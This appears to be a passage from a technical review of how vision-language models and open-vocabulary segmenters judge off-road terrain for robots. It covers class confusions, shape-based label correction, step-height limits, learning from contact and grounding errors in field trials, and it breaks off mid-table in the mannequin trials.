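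Networks trained on terrain have similar trouble with surfaces that look alike. In *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026), every learned method compared did poorly on bare playground dirt. Their training images showed dirt from a pathway, and the playground dirt looked more like sand.

A third cause lies in the image vectors themselves. Many open-vocabulary segmenters rely on CLIP, a widely used model that learned to match images with captions. When software takes a vector from each small patch instead of the whole image, the result is noisy and changes with the viewpoint. OTAS reduces the noise in four steps:

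1. DINOv2, a model trained on images without text, computes a second vector for every patch.
2. A clustering algorithm groups patches whose DINOv2 vectors are similar.
3. OTAS averages the CLIP vectors within each group.
4. It compares each average with the phrase in the prompt.

Schwaiger and colleagues measured the effect of averaging on ORFD, a dataset for finding drivable ground. IoU rose from 68.3% without averaging to 84.7% with the smaller version of OTAS, and to 91.7% after a final step that sharpened the outlines. Noise clearly matters, but averaging cannot help when one group contains two classes. Alamikkotervo and Ojala found that OTAS often confused dirt with gravel and foliage with trunks.

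The prompt is a further source of error. The software gives each point the highest-scoring name on the list, so points that belong to one name can go to a similar one. The RELLIS-3D list contains "water", "puddle" and "mud", and a shallow pond could score well on all three. *Training-Free Class Purification for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) proposes a method that first removes redundant names from the list, then looks for names that match the same parts of an image and uses more detailed descriptions to decide between them.

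Sometimes a dataset's name for a class is a poor choice. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024), the paper behind DINOv2.txt, notes that captions often use "people" but rarely "person". It also lists "vegetation" as a problematic name. Replacing the class names in ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, with words closer to the model's image vectors added up to 2.1 points of mIoU, but finding those words required the correct outlines.

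### Correcting the names with shape

Trees, bushes and grass look alike in colour and texture but differ in height and form. Alamikkotervo and Ojala use this to correct the image model's labels, without any labelled data:

1. For each lidar point, they compute its elevation above the lowest point within 50 cm horizontally.
2. They compute its sphericity from the spread of the points within 50 cm in all directions. If λ₁ is the variance along the direction of greatest spread and λ₃ along the direction of least spread, sphericity is λ₃/λ₁. It is close to 0 for flat ground and higher for leaves, which scatter points in every direction.
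3. For each class, they take the points where that class had the highest score and keep the 5% with the highest confidence. They use these to build a histogram of elevation and sphericity.
4. They look up every point in each histogram and multiply the image score by the histogram value raised to the power of 0.25.

The small exponent limits the influence of shape. Suppose the image model scores a point 0.5 for grass and 0.3 for bush. The point's combination of elevation and sphericity accounts for 0.16% of the grass histogram and 2.56% of the bush histogram, a ratio of 16 to 1 in favour of bush. Raising these shares to the power of 0.25 gives 0.2 and 0.4, which reduces the ratio to 2 to 1. The new scores are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for grass and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for bush, so the label changes from grass to bush.

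With SAM 3, the correction had very different effects on different classes:

| Dataset | Class | SAM 3 alone (IoU, %) | With shape (IoU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELLIS-3D | Bush | 7.2 | 49.4 |
| RELLIS-3D | Water | 0.0 | 28.7 |
| RELLIS-3D | Grass | 73.4 | 82.2 |
| RELLIS-3D | Puddle | 28.5 | 33.7 |
| RELLIS-3D | Mud | 30.2 | 30.6 |
| RELLIS-3D | Fence | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| RELLIS-3D | Pole | 0.3 | 0.2 |
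| WildScenes | Grass | 57.0 | 67.8 |
| WildScenes | Dirt | 69.8 | 77.7 |
| WildScenes | Bush | 13.4 | 17.2 |
| WildScenes | Fence | 48.3 | 44.0 |
| WildScenes | Mud | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On RELLIS-3D, mIoU rose from 28.1% to 34.4% and accuracy from 73.9% to 82.8%. The bush and water classes account for about 5.5 of the 6.3 points gained in mIoU. The score for grass rose along with the score for bush, while the score for trees fell slightly, so SAM 3 had probably labelled many bushes as grass. The gains on WildScenes were smaller, at 1.7 points of mIoU and 2.1 points of accuracy.

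The improvement on water is surprising, since a pond is about as flat as mud or a puddle. It occurred only with SAM 3, while OpenSeg and DINOv2.txt stayed at zero after the same correction. Because the method multiplies existing scores, it can do little for a class that the image model scored near zero. SAM 3 may have ranked water a close second on those points, perhaps behind "puddle", so a small change in the scores was enough. Even with the correction, an IoU of 28.7% means SAM 3 could still miss as much as 71% of the water.

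Fences and poles did not benefit because their histograms closely resemble each other and the histogram for barriers. All three classes stand above the ground and have low sphericity, whether they are flat like a wall or thin like a post. The histograms also depend on SAM 3's most confident labels, so if those labels are wrong, the shape information is wrong too.

Lidar contains enough information to recognise many poles. A network that Jiang and colleagues trained on labelled scans scored 56.3% on them. Adding linearity, a measure of how far points stretch along one line, might therefore help. Flat ground is harder to classify by shape, because dry dirt and wet mud can have identical elevation and sphericity.

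### How trained networks compare

WildScenes allows a rough comparison with a trained network because the class names match. Mask2Former had the highest mIoU of the image networks that Vidanapathirana and colleagues trained on the dataset:

| Class | SAM 3, zero-shot (IoU, %) | Mask2Former, trained (IoU, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 82.3 | 64.2 |
| Tree foliage | 78.5 | 86.2 |
| Dirt | 69.8 | 74.7 |
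| Grass | 57.0 | 63.0 |
| Gravel | 50.7 | 7.4 |
| Fence | 48.3 | 0.5 |
| Tree trunk | 48.1 | 63.3 |
| Rock | 42.7 | 60.1 |
| Log | 35.8 | 46.9 |
| Bush | 13.4 | 23.2 |
| Mud | 0.0 | 21.4 |

Mask2Former was scored on image pixels and SAM 3 on lidar points, and Mask2Former chose among 15 classes instead of 11, so small differences between their scores mean little, but large ones are still informative. Training helped Mask2Former most with mud, rocks and tree trunks. SAM 3 was far better on fences, where Mask2Former had trained on a different design from the one in the test images. SAM 3 recognised the fences without being trained on that design, which is the main promise of zero-shot perception.

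Training helped more on RELLIS-3D. The image network with an IoU under 1% on deep water reached 70.3% on bushes, 71.5% on puddles and 41.9% on fences, all far above SAM 3's scores. It scored 2.9% on logs and 6.9% on poles. Jiang and colleagues attribute the worst results to a lack of labelled examples. Trained models can therefore also score near zero on water, although Mask2Former scored 66.0% on water in WildScenes.

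Much higher scores for trained networks usually come from merging classes. *A Cross-Scale Decoder with Token Refinement for Off-Road Semantic Segmentation* (Choi and An, 2026) reports an mIoU of 75.4% on RELLIS-3D, but over six groups of classes. One group, "Forbidden", contains both water and bushes, so labelling a pond as a bush counts as correct. Because bushes are far more common, a network could miss every pond and barely lower its score for the group. The gap between this 75.4% and SAM 3's 28.1% is therefore very weak evidence of which model recognises water better.

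OTAS's scores vary widely with the task. Its larger version reached an IoU of 94.3% on ORFD, where it only had to separate drivable ground from everything else, but the method's mIoU on the 13 RELLIS-3D classes was 20.1%. Schwaiger and colleagues report about 48.5% in their own test on six RELLIS-3D classes. They searched for one class at a time, so OTAS did not have to choose between terrain names.

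The paper's averaging may also have raised that figure. In its 3D tests, one method has a recall of exactly 50% and identical precision and IoU. This pattern appears when a method labels every point as target, or every point as background, and the researchers average the scores for the two classes. If they also averaged this way on RELLIS-3D, a model that marked nothing would score close to 50% on a rare class.

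### Why ROAM's benchmark gives a better picture

Miki and colleagues tested several VLMs in their ROAM system on 372 simulated scenes from the TartanGround dataset. The IoU between ROAM's risk maps and the reference maps was 0.853 with GPT-4o, 0.851 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 0.837 with the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, but only 0.656 with Qwen 2.5 VL 7B.

These scores are coarser than the class-by-class results. A risk map needs a suitable risk for each point rather than the right name, so confusing dirt with gravel often has no effect. The scores can also hide a serious error. In the invented scene with the pond, suppose that trees and water count as dangerous and that grass and mud count as safe. The model correctly marks 2,400 of the 2,600 dangerous points and raises no false alarms, so its IoU for dangerous ground is 0.923, even though it marks the entire pond as safe. The scores also don't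 measure whether the assigned risks suit a particular robot.

The studies also differ in how they choose class names. Alamikkotervo and Ojala gave their models every class in the dataset, including those absent from the scene, whereas ROAM's VLM picks a short list that fits the scene. The fixed table of 55 labels did worse than those lists in the earlier comparison, and a table of nine labels did worse still, with an IoU of 0.587 against 0.665.

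The short table has no entry for water, mud or gravel. The long table contains overlapping names. This is harmless for "gravel ground" and "gravel path" because both have a risk of 0.2. But "grass" has a risk of 0.3 and "vegetation" a risk of 1.0, so a pixel split evenly between them gets a risk of 0.65.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the names, because the tables fixed the risk values too. Competing names may have been a small factor in these scenes. ROAM's prompt normally includes a rule against using similar labels together, and removing that rule along with the other terrain guidelines lowered IoU by only 0.004.

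Simulation probably also made the task easier, since rendered scenes are unlikely to reproduce all the blurred edges and mixed vegetation of a real trail. On two hikes in the Alps, operators had to step in five times. Miki and colleagues attribute four of these interventions to the segmenter, one to a gate that the robot could not fit through, and none to the VLM's labels. The sample is small, but it suggests that recognising a fence or a lake in a scene is easier than deciding which pixels belong to it.

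## Judging whether this robot can cross: what appearance does not show

A correct terrain label is not enough to tell whether the robot can cross. "Mud" can describe both a thin film over rock and a layer deep enough to trap a wheel. The system must also judge how this particular robot would fare on this patch, and even if every label is right, it can make a false-safe error by judging dangerous ground safe to cross.

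Ku and colleagues defend judging terrain by appearance because ground that looks like loose sand or a rock field is likely to behave like it. This assumption is reasonable for most ground but fails when the danger lies below the surface. *VLM-GroNav* (Elnoor, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2024) points out that ground can look solid in a picture but give way under the robot's weight. Miki and colleagues give thin ice, deep mud and loose gravel as cases where a robot learns the risk mostly by touching the ground.

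Water depth is just as hard to judge. Opaque brown water can look the same whether it is 5 cm or 50 cm deep, so even a perfect VLM could only guess the depth from surrounding clues, such as tyre tracks or the slope of the banks.

### Does the judgement change with the robot?

Developers usually describe the robot in the prompt. Potnis and colleagues include how it moves and its dimensions, for example "a wheeled robot, 0.3 m ground clearance". ROAM's prompt states that the robot can climb stairs and rocky paths but cannot cross water. With the water rule, the VLM does not have to judge depth, but the robot must detour around even shallow puddles.

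It is hard to tell how much the VLM uses such a description of the robot. When Miki and colleagues replaced it with a generic sentence about an autonomous robot, overlap with the reference risk maps (IoU) fell only from 0.827 to 0.819 on the simulated scenes. The VLM may have ignored the description, but more likely the scenes consisted mostly of things like walls and paved paths, each of which poses much the same risk to almost any ground robot. Either way, a high score on this benchmark doesn't show that the VLM could adapt its answers to a different robot.

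Capezzuto, Tommaselli and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments*. Their system, CAT, was trained on recorded robot drives, so it is not zero-shot, but some of its information about each robot comes from a VLM that rates ten terrain types for that robot. The researchers took NaviTrace scenes in which people had drawn different routes for a wheeled and a legged robot, and kept only the ground that belonged to just one route. They then measured how often CAT scored a pixel on the robot's own route higher than a pixel on the other robot's route.

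CAT reached 0.567 for the wheeled robot and 0.540 for the legged one, where guessing would give 0.5. With the same rating for every terrain type, it reached 0.543 and 0.517, so the VLM's ratings added only about 0.02.

The low legged score is not a concern, since a legged robot can usually walk the wheeled robot's route too. The wheeled score matters more, because the legged routes include stairs and rough ground that a wheeled robot can't handle. Still, a drawn route shows where a person would send the robot, not everything it could cross, and Capezzuto and colleagues warn that people may misjudge a particular robot's limits. CAT did better in a field test with an obvious hazard, a staircase. Its map marked the staircase as unsafe for the wheeled robot, which turned away in 7 of 10 runs. The researchers attribute the other three runs to the planner, which cut through the marked area.

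### Rating puddles from photographs

Germann and colleagues tested this kind of judgement on water. They collected 195 photographs, some from RUGD and RELLIS-3D, showing 254 bodies of water. Seven people rated each body of water for two robots, the wheeled Clearpath Husky and the four-legged Unitree B1, which gives 508 cases. The raters estimated whether the robot could cross without getting stuck or damaged, on a scale of 1 (smooth), 2 (rough), 3 (bumpy) and 4 (non-navigable).

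Four VLMs then rated the same water from the photograph and a prompt that described the robot and the scale. They also received hand-drawn outlines of the water, so the test excludes any errors in finding it. GPT-4o generalised better than the three smaller models, but even its F1 score was no higher than 0.51 for any of the four ratings. F1 combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

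An F1 of 0.51 for "non-navigable" could come from a model that finds 90% of the dangerous water with a precision of 36%, which would send a robot on many needless detours. It could also come from a model that finds only 36% of the dangerous water with a precision of 90%, so that the robot would treat most of it as safe. Germann and colleagues don't report which case is closer to their model's performance. Their score, like mIoU, also gives all confusions between classes the same weight.

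The human ratings are uncertain too. Their standard deviation was below 1.0 in most cases, which the researchers call a reasonable level of consensus. That is a generous standard on a four-point scale, because seven people choosing at random would average a standard deviation of about 1.0 to 1.1. For example, ratings of 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 have a standard deviation of only about 0.8, even though two people think the robot can cross with little trouble and two think it must stay out.

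Some of the VLMs' apparent errors may therefore reflect disagreement among the raters. The study doesn't score any one rater against the other six, so it is unclear how far 0.51 is below what a person would score.

Even full agreement would not have proved the ratings correct, because no robot drove into the water, and seven people looking at the same photograph can all misjudge a depth it doesn't show. Germann and colleagues recommend using raters with field experience of the robots. They found that these VLMs matched human opinion poorly, but they did not measure how often a robot following the VLMs' ratings would have got stuck.

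The models are also old. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, and its provider has since withdrawn it. The other three had 4 to 8 billion parameters, in a compressed form that could run on a robot. Their ratings changed with the wording of the prompt and with the setting that controls randomness. With some prompts, the models gave no usable rating. Newer VLMs would probably do better, but no one appears to have published a repeat of the test with them.

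Tests of related skills fill only part of this gap. *Robotic Perception with a Large Tactile-Vision-Language Model for Physical Property Inference* (2025) compared a model's ratings of materials with laboratory measurements of hardness, elasticity and roughness. From images alone, the rank correlations were between 0.31 and 0.45, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Adding a touch sensor raised all three. *PhysGS* (2025) asked GPT-4V to estimate the friction of terrain from a photograph, but compared its answers with the average friction for each type of surface. A model could do well on that test by recognising the type of surface, without noticing that a particular patch was unusually slippery.

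### Stairs and a hard limit

A more recent test used stairs, which make for a much cleaner test because the right answer can be found by measuring step height. Miki and colleagues took 27 photographs of staircases with steps between 13 and 18 cm high and showed them to three generations of Gemini. With ROAM's usual prompt, which says that the robot can climb stairs, all three models rated the stairs low risk. They then added a rule that steps above a height limit must get the maximum risk, and tried limits of 10 cm and then 15 cm.

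| Limit in the prompt | Height of the steps | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.0 and 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 13 to 18 cm | Often passed | All blocked |
| 15 cm | 15.5 to 16 cm | All passed | Repeatedly passed |
| 15 cm | 17 to 18 cm | All passed | All blocked |

In a separate test, the researchers asked only for the height of the steps. Gemini 2.5 was wrong by about 1.8 cm on average, with some errors above 5 cm, and the two newer models were wrong by about 0.7 cm. Even errors this small matter near the robot's 15 cm limit. One estimate put a 15.5 cm step at 15.0 cm, which would let the robot try to climb it.

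With a hard limit, an error leads to a wrong decision whenever it carries the estimate across the limit, however small the error is. A rough calculation shows how often this would happen. Assume that the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. An average error of 0.7 cm then corresponds to a standard deviation of σ = 0.7 × √(π/2), or about 0.88 cm. If the software passes only steps whose estimated height is at least m below the 15 cm limit, the chance of passing a step with a true height of h is:

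P(pass) = Φ((15 − m − h) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares no margin with a margin of 2 cm:

| True height | Chance of passing, no margin | Chance of passing, 2 cm margin |
|---|---|---|
| 13.0 cm (climbable) | 99% | 50% |
| 14.0 cm (climbable) | 87% | 13% |
| 14.5 cm (climbable) | 72% | 4% |
| 15.5 cm (too high) | 28% | 0.2% |
| 16.0 cm (too high) | 13% | 0.03% |
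| 17.0 cm (too high) | 1% | Under 0.01% |

The margin nearly eliminates false-safe errors, but the robot then refuses half of all 13 cm steps and almost every 14.5 cm step, although it could climb them. With Gemini 2.5's average error, the same protection would require a margin of about 5 cm. The newer models therefore need about 3 cm less margin, which matters for a robot that has to use stairs.

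Actual errors are probably larger and less consistent than this. Miki and colleagues report that errors of up to a few centimetres remain even in the newer models, and a margin that covered an error of just over 2 cm would rule out every staircase in the test. The estimates for a single staircase also changed with the viewpoint and the camera's field of view. The 27 photographs show the same staircases repeatedly, so the average of 0.7 cm rests on fewer than 27 independent cases.

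In the same study, estimates tended to drift towards a limit stated in the prompt. It may therefore be safer to ask the VLM only for the height and let ordinary software compare the answer with the limit.

For step height, ROAM relies on the elevation map and the trained walking controller, not the VLM. This kind of geometric check works because lidar and depth cameras can measure a step. They can't measure how firm mud is, and designers have no equivalent of the 0.7 cm figure from which to calculate a margin for mud.

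### How far general rules about terrain go

Even if a model's ratings on a fixed scale are unreliable, it might still identify which of two patches is easier to cross. Schwaiger and colleagues tested this on WayFAST, a set of outdoor images in which people had marked one point in each pair as easier to cross, or both as equal. The human disagreement rate (HDR) is the share of pairs on which the model's answer differs from the person's.

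The model gives each point a score from 0 to 1, and the software treats two points as equal if their scores differ by no more than a threshold τ. Suppose a person marks a path as easier to cross than a bush, and the model scores them 0.8 and 0.6. With τ = 0.1 the scores match the person's judgement, but with τ = 0.25 the software treats the two points as equal, which counts as a disagreement.

The simplest method in the study is a static prompt, which scores each point by its similarity to the word "tarmac". The researchers' own method starts from a "language prior". A language model wrote 307 comparisons between descriptions of terrain, and the software grouped these descriptions into 16 prototypes, each a direction in the VLM's vector space. It then learned a traversability value t from 0 to 1 for each prototype. A patch of ground gets the average of these values, weighted by how similar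 it is to each prototype:

s = π₁t₁ + π₂t₂ + … + π₁₆t₁₆

The weights π add up to one. Training up to this point uses only text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the prototypes and their values using human comparisons of real images.

| Method | HDR at τ = 0.1 | HDR at τ = 0.25 | HDR at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every pair equal | 35.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Static prompt ("tarmac") | 23.9% | 34.4% | 35% |
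| Language prior | 27.0% | 26.3% | 32.3% |
| Language prior, then trained on RUGD | 30.9% | 19.9% | 24.1% |
| Language prior, then fine-tuned on WayFAST | 17.1% | 12.3% | 21.8% |

The first row is not from the study but follows from the test labels, since people judged one point easier in 1,738 of the 4,965 pairs. The static prompt offers no improvement over that row at τ = 0.5 and almost none at τ = 0.25, because its scores rarely differ enough to separate good ground from bad. But at τ = 0.1 it beats the language prior.

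At a threshold of τ = 0.25, the language prior, which consists of general rules written by a language model, reduces disagreement from 35.0% to 26.3%. Fine-tuning reduces it to 12.3%, so the rules achieve a little over a third of the reduction that fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning used almost 20,000 human comparisons on images from the same dataset, so the fine-tuned model is no longer zero-shot. Training on labels from RUGD, a different dataset, helped at the two higher thresholds but not at τ = 0.1.

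Even a low HDR would not be enough for safety. Like the F1 scores in the water study, HDR gives every mistake the same weight and depends on human judgements. Ranking two routes also doesn't establish whether the better one is good enough for the robot to use.

Schwaiger and colleagues also examined what the prototypes had come to represent, using a tool that finds the closest matching description for each one. Many results made sense. Prototypes matched to "asphalt" and "soil" had high values, meaning easy to cross, while those matched to "building" and "retaining wall" had low values. But the prototype matched to "ditch" also had a high value.

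The error may be in the description, not the value. Another prototype's description changed from "sky" to "motorcycle" after fine-tuning, and the researchers suggest that the model's vectors for different concepts lie too close together to be named reliably. Either the description is right and the model would send a robot towards ditches, or it is wrong and an engineer can't check the model's safety by reading the descriptions.

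### Learning from contact

A robot can also measure the ground by moving over it. Elnoor and colleagues built VLM-GroNav to pass such measurements back to the VLM:

1. GPT-4o names the terrain types in an aerial image and, taking the weather into account, makes a first estimate of how easy each is to cross.
2. The robot measures the ground beneath it. On a legged robot, software adds up the squared forces at the joints, which indicate how much the ground gives way. On a wheeled robot, it compares the distance the wheels have turned with the distance the robot has moved according to lidar. If the wheels turn through 1 m and the robot advances 0.7 m, it has slipped by 0.3 m.
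3. The software pairs each measurement with images of the same patch of ground.
4. GPT-4o receives these pairs as worked examples and revises its estimates, and the planner changes the route if necessary.

The researchers compared the full system with a version that left out the worked examples, in 10 trials for each of four settings:

| Robot and terrain | Successes with examples | Successes without examples |
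|---|---|---|
| Legged: dry grass, muddy grass, concrete | 10 | 9 |
| Legged: dry grass, sand, concrete | 10 | 6 |
| Wheeled: concrete, dry grass, muddy grass | 9 | 6 |
| Wheeled: concrete, snow, muddy grass | 9 | 5 |

In total, the robots succeeded in 38 of 40 trials with the examples and 26 of 40 without them, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. A newer VLM might need the examples less. Success meant reaching the goal without freezing or hitting an obstacle, so a robot that stepped into mud, measured it and then went around the rest still succeeded. These figures therefore don't show how often the robots entered bad ground before learning to avoid it.

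In *Don't Fool Me Twice*, Ravie, Jong and colleagues (2026) use the VLM only after something has gone wrong. Their system, DFM2, continually compares the robot's planned path with its actual one. When the gap exceeds a threshold, the software sends a VLM the camera images and a short description of what happened, and asks for the likely cause. It then stores the visual features of the object identified as the cause in a "danger library", along with an estimate of how the disturbance weakens with distance. The robot plans around similar objects it sees later.

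In a simulated warehouse with fans, vents and open windows, a drone survived 81.8% of its flights with DFM2, 59.1% when a VLM listed possible hazards in advance, and 40.9% when it avoided obstacles by shape alone. These percentages fit 18, 13 and 9 successes out of 22, although the paper reports 25 trials. The researchers also tested DFM2 on a wheeled robot in corridors, where blank sheets disrupted the robot's position estimate, but they did not test it on outdoor terrain.

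Asking afterwards has an advantage because the VLM has to explain only one event instead of listing everything that might go wrong. In a 40-second run, asking in advance produced 30 to 40 possible hazards, only one of which affected the robot. Asking afterwards identified the cause with a precision of 66% to 86%, depending on the VLM. When the VLM is wrong, the robot may learn to avoid a harmless object while the real cause stays out of the library. The cause must also be visible, so the VLM may not identify soft ground under ordinary-looking grass.

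Both methods require the robot to encounter a hazard before it can learn from it. Potnis and colleagues warn that methods that learn from contact could be dangerous in hazardous places. The risk depends on the hazard. Loose sand or slippery grass will often slow a robot before trapping it, which leaves time to reverse. But a robot may have no warning of thin ice or a steep drop, and the first contact could destroy it.

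Contact also lets a robot measure only the ground it has already crossed. The legged robot in *Towards Proprioceptive Terrain Mapping with Quadruped Robots* (2025), for example, records slip and energy use as it walks. To predict what lies ahead, VLM-GroNav and DFM2 assume that ground or objects that look alike will behave alike, the same assumption that makes appearance an unreliable guide. Crossing a shallow brown puddle safely would suggest that a deep one is safe too, because the two look alike.

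A designer could limit this risk by having a bad experience lower the rating of all similar-looking ground, while a good one raises the rating only of the ground the robot has crossed. The robot would then still detour around the next shallow puddle.

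## Placing the hazard: errors between the word, the pixels and the ground

A VLM can name a lake and rate it as too dangerous to enter, and the robot may still walk in. To avoid the lake, the system must match the word "lake" to the right pixels, and those pixels to the right cells of the hazard map. Researchers call this step grounding. In a grounding error, the system has the right word but matches it to the wrong region, to a region that is too large or too small, or to no region at all.

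### How a correct word ends up in the wrong place

| Error | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed region | The VLM lists a fence, but the segmenter marks no pixels as fence | False-safe |
| Region too small | The outline of a person leaves out the legs | False-safe at the edges |
| Region too large | The outline of a lake takes in the path beside it | False alarm |
| Wrong object | A "do not step" sign is on a pallet, but the VLM forbids the grass | False-safe on the pallet, false alarm on the grass |
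| Invented object | The segmenter marks bare ground as rocks | False alarm |
| Wrong place on the ground | The outline is right, but the software puts it half a metre too far away | False-safe at the near edge, false alarm beyond the far edge |

These results apply when the label names a hazard. For a label such as "path", an outline that is too large lets the robot drive onto dangerous ground, and one that is too small keeps it off safe ground.

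Models often locate objects that aren't there because many of them rarely answer that something is absent. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (2026) reports that VLMs tend to return coordinates even when an object is missing or hidden. *GroundingME* (2025), a benchmark of 1,005 samples, includes descriptions with a subtle error that a model should reject, and most models scored 0% on these. A robot that queries such a model for "the path" could get a location in a field that has no path.

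### From pixels to the ground

To place an outline on the map, software has to work out where each pixel's line of sight meets the ground. If the ground is flat and the camera is at height h, a pixel that looks down at an angle θ below the horizontal meets the ground at a distance of:

d = h / tan θ

Far from the robot, the line of sight is almost parallel to the ground, so a tiny change in its angle greatly changes where it meets the ground. The table below shows how far the estimated position of a lake's near edge moves if the camera is 0.6 m high and the software's estimate of its tilt is wrong by 1°.

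The last column is for a stereo camera that measures depth directly. Its error is roughly z²e/(fB), where z is the distance, e is the matching error (0.25 pixels here), f is the focal length (640 pixels) and B is the spacing between the lenses (5 cm). All these settings are invented.

| True distance to the edge | Shift from a 1° tilt error | Shift in 4 cm map cells | Shift from the depth error |
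|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 4.1 cm | 1 | 0.8 cm |
| 2 m | 13.5 cm | 3 | 3.1 cm |
| 4 m | 53.9 cm | 13 | 12.5 cm |

If the tilt error pushes the edge away from the robot, the map shows the first 54 cm of a lake 4 m away as safe. An error in the other direction moves the edge 43 cm closer and causes a false alarm. The shift shrinks as the robot approaches, so the map becomes more accurate as long as new measurements replace the old ones.

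A walking robot can easily produce an error of 1°, for example when its body pitches at 20° per second and the software pairs an image with a pose estimate that is 50 ms old. A slightly misplaced outline has the same effect. In their ROAM system, Miki and colleagues used a front camera with a 198° field of view and shrank its images to 640 pixels wide for the VLM, so one pixel spans about 0.3°. If the segmenter works at a similar resolution, an outline that is three pixels off also moves the edge by about 1°.

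Slopes also cause errors if the software assumes flat ground, as OWLS does. With the same camera height, a ditch 3 m away up a 5% slope would appear on the map at 4 m, and the robot would reach it a metre early.

Measured depth largely avoids these problems. If the software knows how far away each pixel is, a 1° tilt error at 4 m moves the point about 7 cm vertically but only 1 cm horizontally. The software must still decide which depth measurements belong to the object, because an outline often includes some background. Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *NavPatch*, do this in four steps:

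1. The software collects the lidar points or depth pixels that fall inside the outline.
2. It groups points that lie within 12 cm of each other and discards groups of fewer than three.
3. It keeps the group nearest to the camera, provided that this group has at least eight points.
4. It projects the group onto the map.

Choosing the nearest group removes a wall visible behind a traffic cone. But if tall grass grows in front of a fence, the nearest group may be the grass. Water could be a worse problem because it produces few lidar returns. A pond with fewer than eight points would never reach the map by this route, even if the VLM named it and the segmenter outlined it perfectly.

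### Two hikes in the Alps

ROAM's two hikes are the most informative field record of grounding errors on natural terrain. The first descended 1,220 m over 10.1 km, from Gornergrat station, over 3,000 m above sea level, to a cable car station near Zermatt. The second covered 2.38 km around the lake Seealpsee, past cows and along narrow paths beside the water. An operator had set coarse waypoints on a satellite image, and ROAM chose the way between them. The robot walked autonomously for 96.7% of the time at Zermatt and 97.5% at Seealpsee.

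Operators had to step in on five occasions:

| Hike | Event | Main cause, according to Miki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Zermatt | The robot walked into a fence at a construction site | Segmentation |
| Zermatt | The robot headed towards a cliff at a second construction site | Segmentation |
| Seealpsee | The robot came close to the shallow edge of the lake | Segmentation |
| Seealpsee | On a steep, slippery slope, the robot chose a way that sloped towards the lake | Segmentation |
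| Seealpsee | A turnstile-style gate was too narrow for the robot | Physical obstacle |

The clearest case is the fence, which blocked the main path and left only a narrow detour. The VLM labelled it as high risk, but the segmenter failed to detect it properly, and the robot walked into it even though it also carried lidar and depth cameras. The operator then guided the robot into the detour, which was so tight that it sometimes stalled and needed several short commands to move forward.

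At the lake, the shallow edge looked much like the surrounding ground, and the segmenter did not separate the two cleanly, though it marked the deeper water correctly. The operator intervened as a precaution, so nobody knows whether the robot would have entered the water. Miki and colleagues think it could have passed unaided on a path farther from the edge.

Near the cliff, large rocks blocked the old path that the waypoints followed, and a new path ran 10 to 20 m to one side. The VLM had marked "gravel path" as the preferred ground, but the segmenter could not distinguish the path from the rocky terrain around it. The operator guided the robot to the new path to prevent a possible fall.

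A better segmenter might not have been enough here. ROAM's map covers only 8 m by 8 m, so a path 10 m away is outside it, except near where the old and new paths split. The outdated waypoints were therefore part of the problem, and counting one main cause per event hides this. On the slippery slope, too, the navigation network's view did not extend far enough ahead to show which way the path went.

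None of the five interventions on this list was caused by a wrong VLM label, which is encouraging but weak evidence that wrong labels rarely cause interventions. Even if they caused 45% of all interventions in the long run, five in a row without one would still happen about 5% of the time. The count also leaves out wrong labels that did not lead to an intervention.

The autonomy rates are even less informative about safety. At Zermatt, a human controlled the robot for 3.3% of the time, or about two minutes per hour, but without those minutes the robot might have fallen off a cliff. Seealpsee has the better autonomy rate even though its operator stepped in about once every 0.8 km, compared with once every 5 km at Zermatt.

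Miki and colleagues describe both Zermatt errors as highly reproducible, because the same visual features repeatedly caused the segmenter to fail. Averaging over more frames would therefore not have fixed them. A newer segmenter than ROAM's, which dates from 2023, might fix them, but SAM 3's uneven scores on fences suggest that the problem persists.

### The same weak point on another robot

Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern on a wheeled robot, in courses made of curtains, floor cables, traffic cones and boxes rather than trails. In NavPatch, a VLM names objects that the lidar map represents badly and chooses a correction for each. The correction can add an obstacle that lidar missed, such as a cable, remove one that the robot may push through, such as a curtain, or extend the forbidden area around a cone. Grounding DINO, a text-driven detector, then locates the object, and SAM 2.1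 outlines it.

The robot completed 43 of 50 runs. However, 40.7% of the corrections the system wrote to the map did not match a real object in that place that needed that correction, and the system never correctly marked 24.9% of the visible objects that needed one. In many of these misses, the VLM had named the right object and correction, but Grounding DINO could not locate the object reliably.

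Many of the false corrections involved distant objects, which cover few pixels. Others came from outdated phrases. The VLM processes the scene every five seconds, while the detector runs about six times a second, so the detector uses each phrase for about 30 frames. If the robot turns away from a cable in the meantime, the detector keeps searching for one and may mark something unrelated. ROAM uses each list of labels for about 60 frames, but it prompts for labels that will stay useful for the next minute, and it has an "other" label for pixels that match none of them.

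The robot succeeded in 86% of runs despite these map errors because many of them lay outside the corridor it drove through. A robot taking a different route across the same map could have encountered them. As with the construction system's corrections, a misplaced removal is more dangerous than a misplaced addition.

Sun and colleagues reduced the false corrections by checking the quality of each observation and requiring support from several frames. With neither safeguard, 68.4% of corrections were false and the robot completed 70% of its runs. With only the multi-frame requirement, it completed 54%, probably because wrong corrections then persisted for longer.

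### The mannequin trials

Miki and colleagues also tested how precisely ROAM could avoid an object. They laid a mannequin on the floor between the robot and its goal and ran ten trials per condition. They compared ROAM with a planner that used only geometry and with ViNT, a trained network that steers by matching the camera view to goal images.

| Condition | Reached the goal | Trials with contact |
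|---|---|---|
| ROAM, fixed posture | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| ROAM, random postures | 10 of 10 | 3, all slight |
| Geometry only, fixed posture | 10 of 10 | 10 |
| ViNT, fixed posture | 6 of 10 | 9 |

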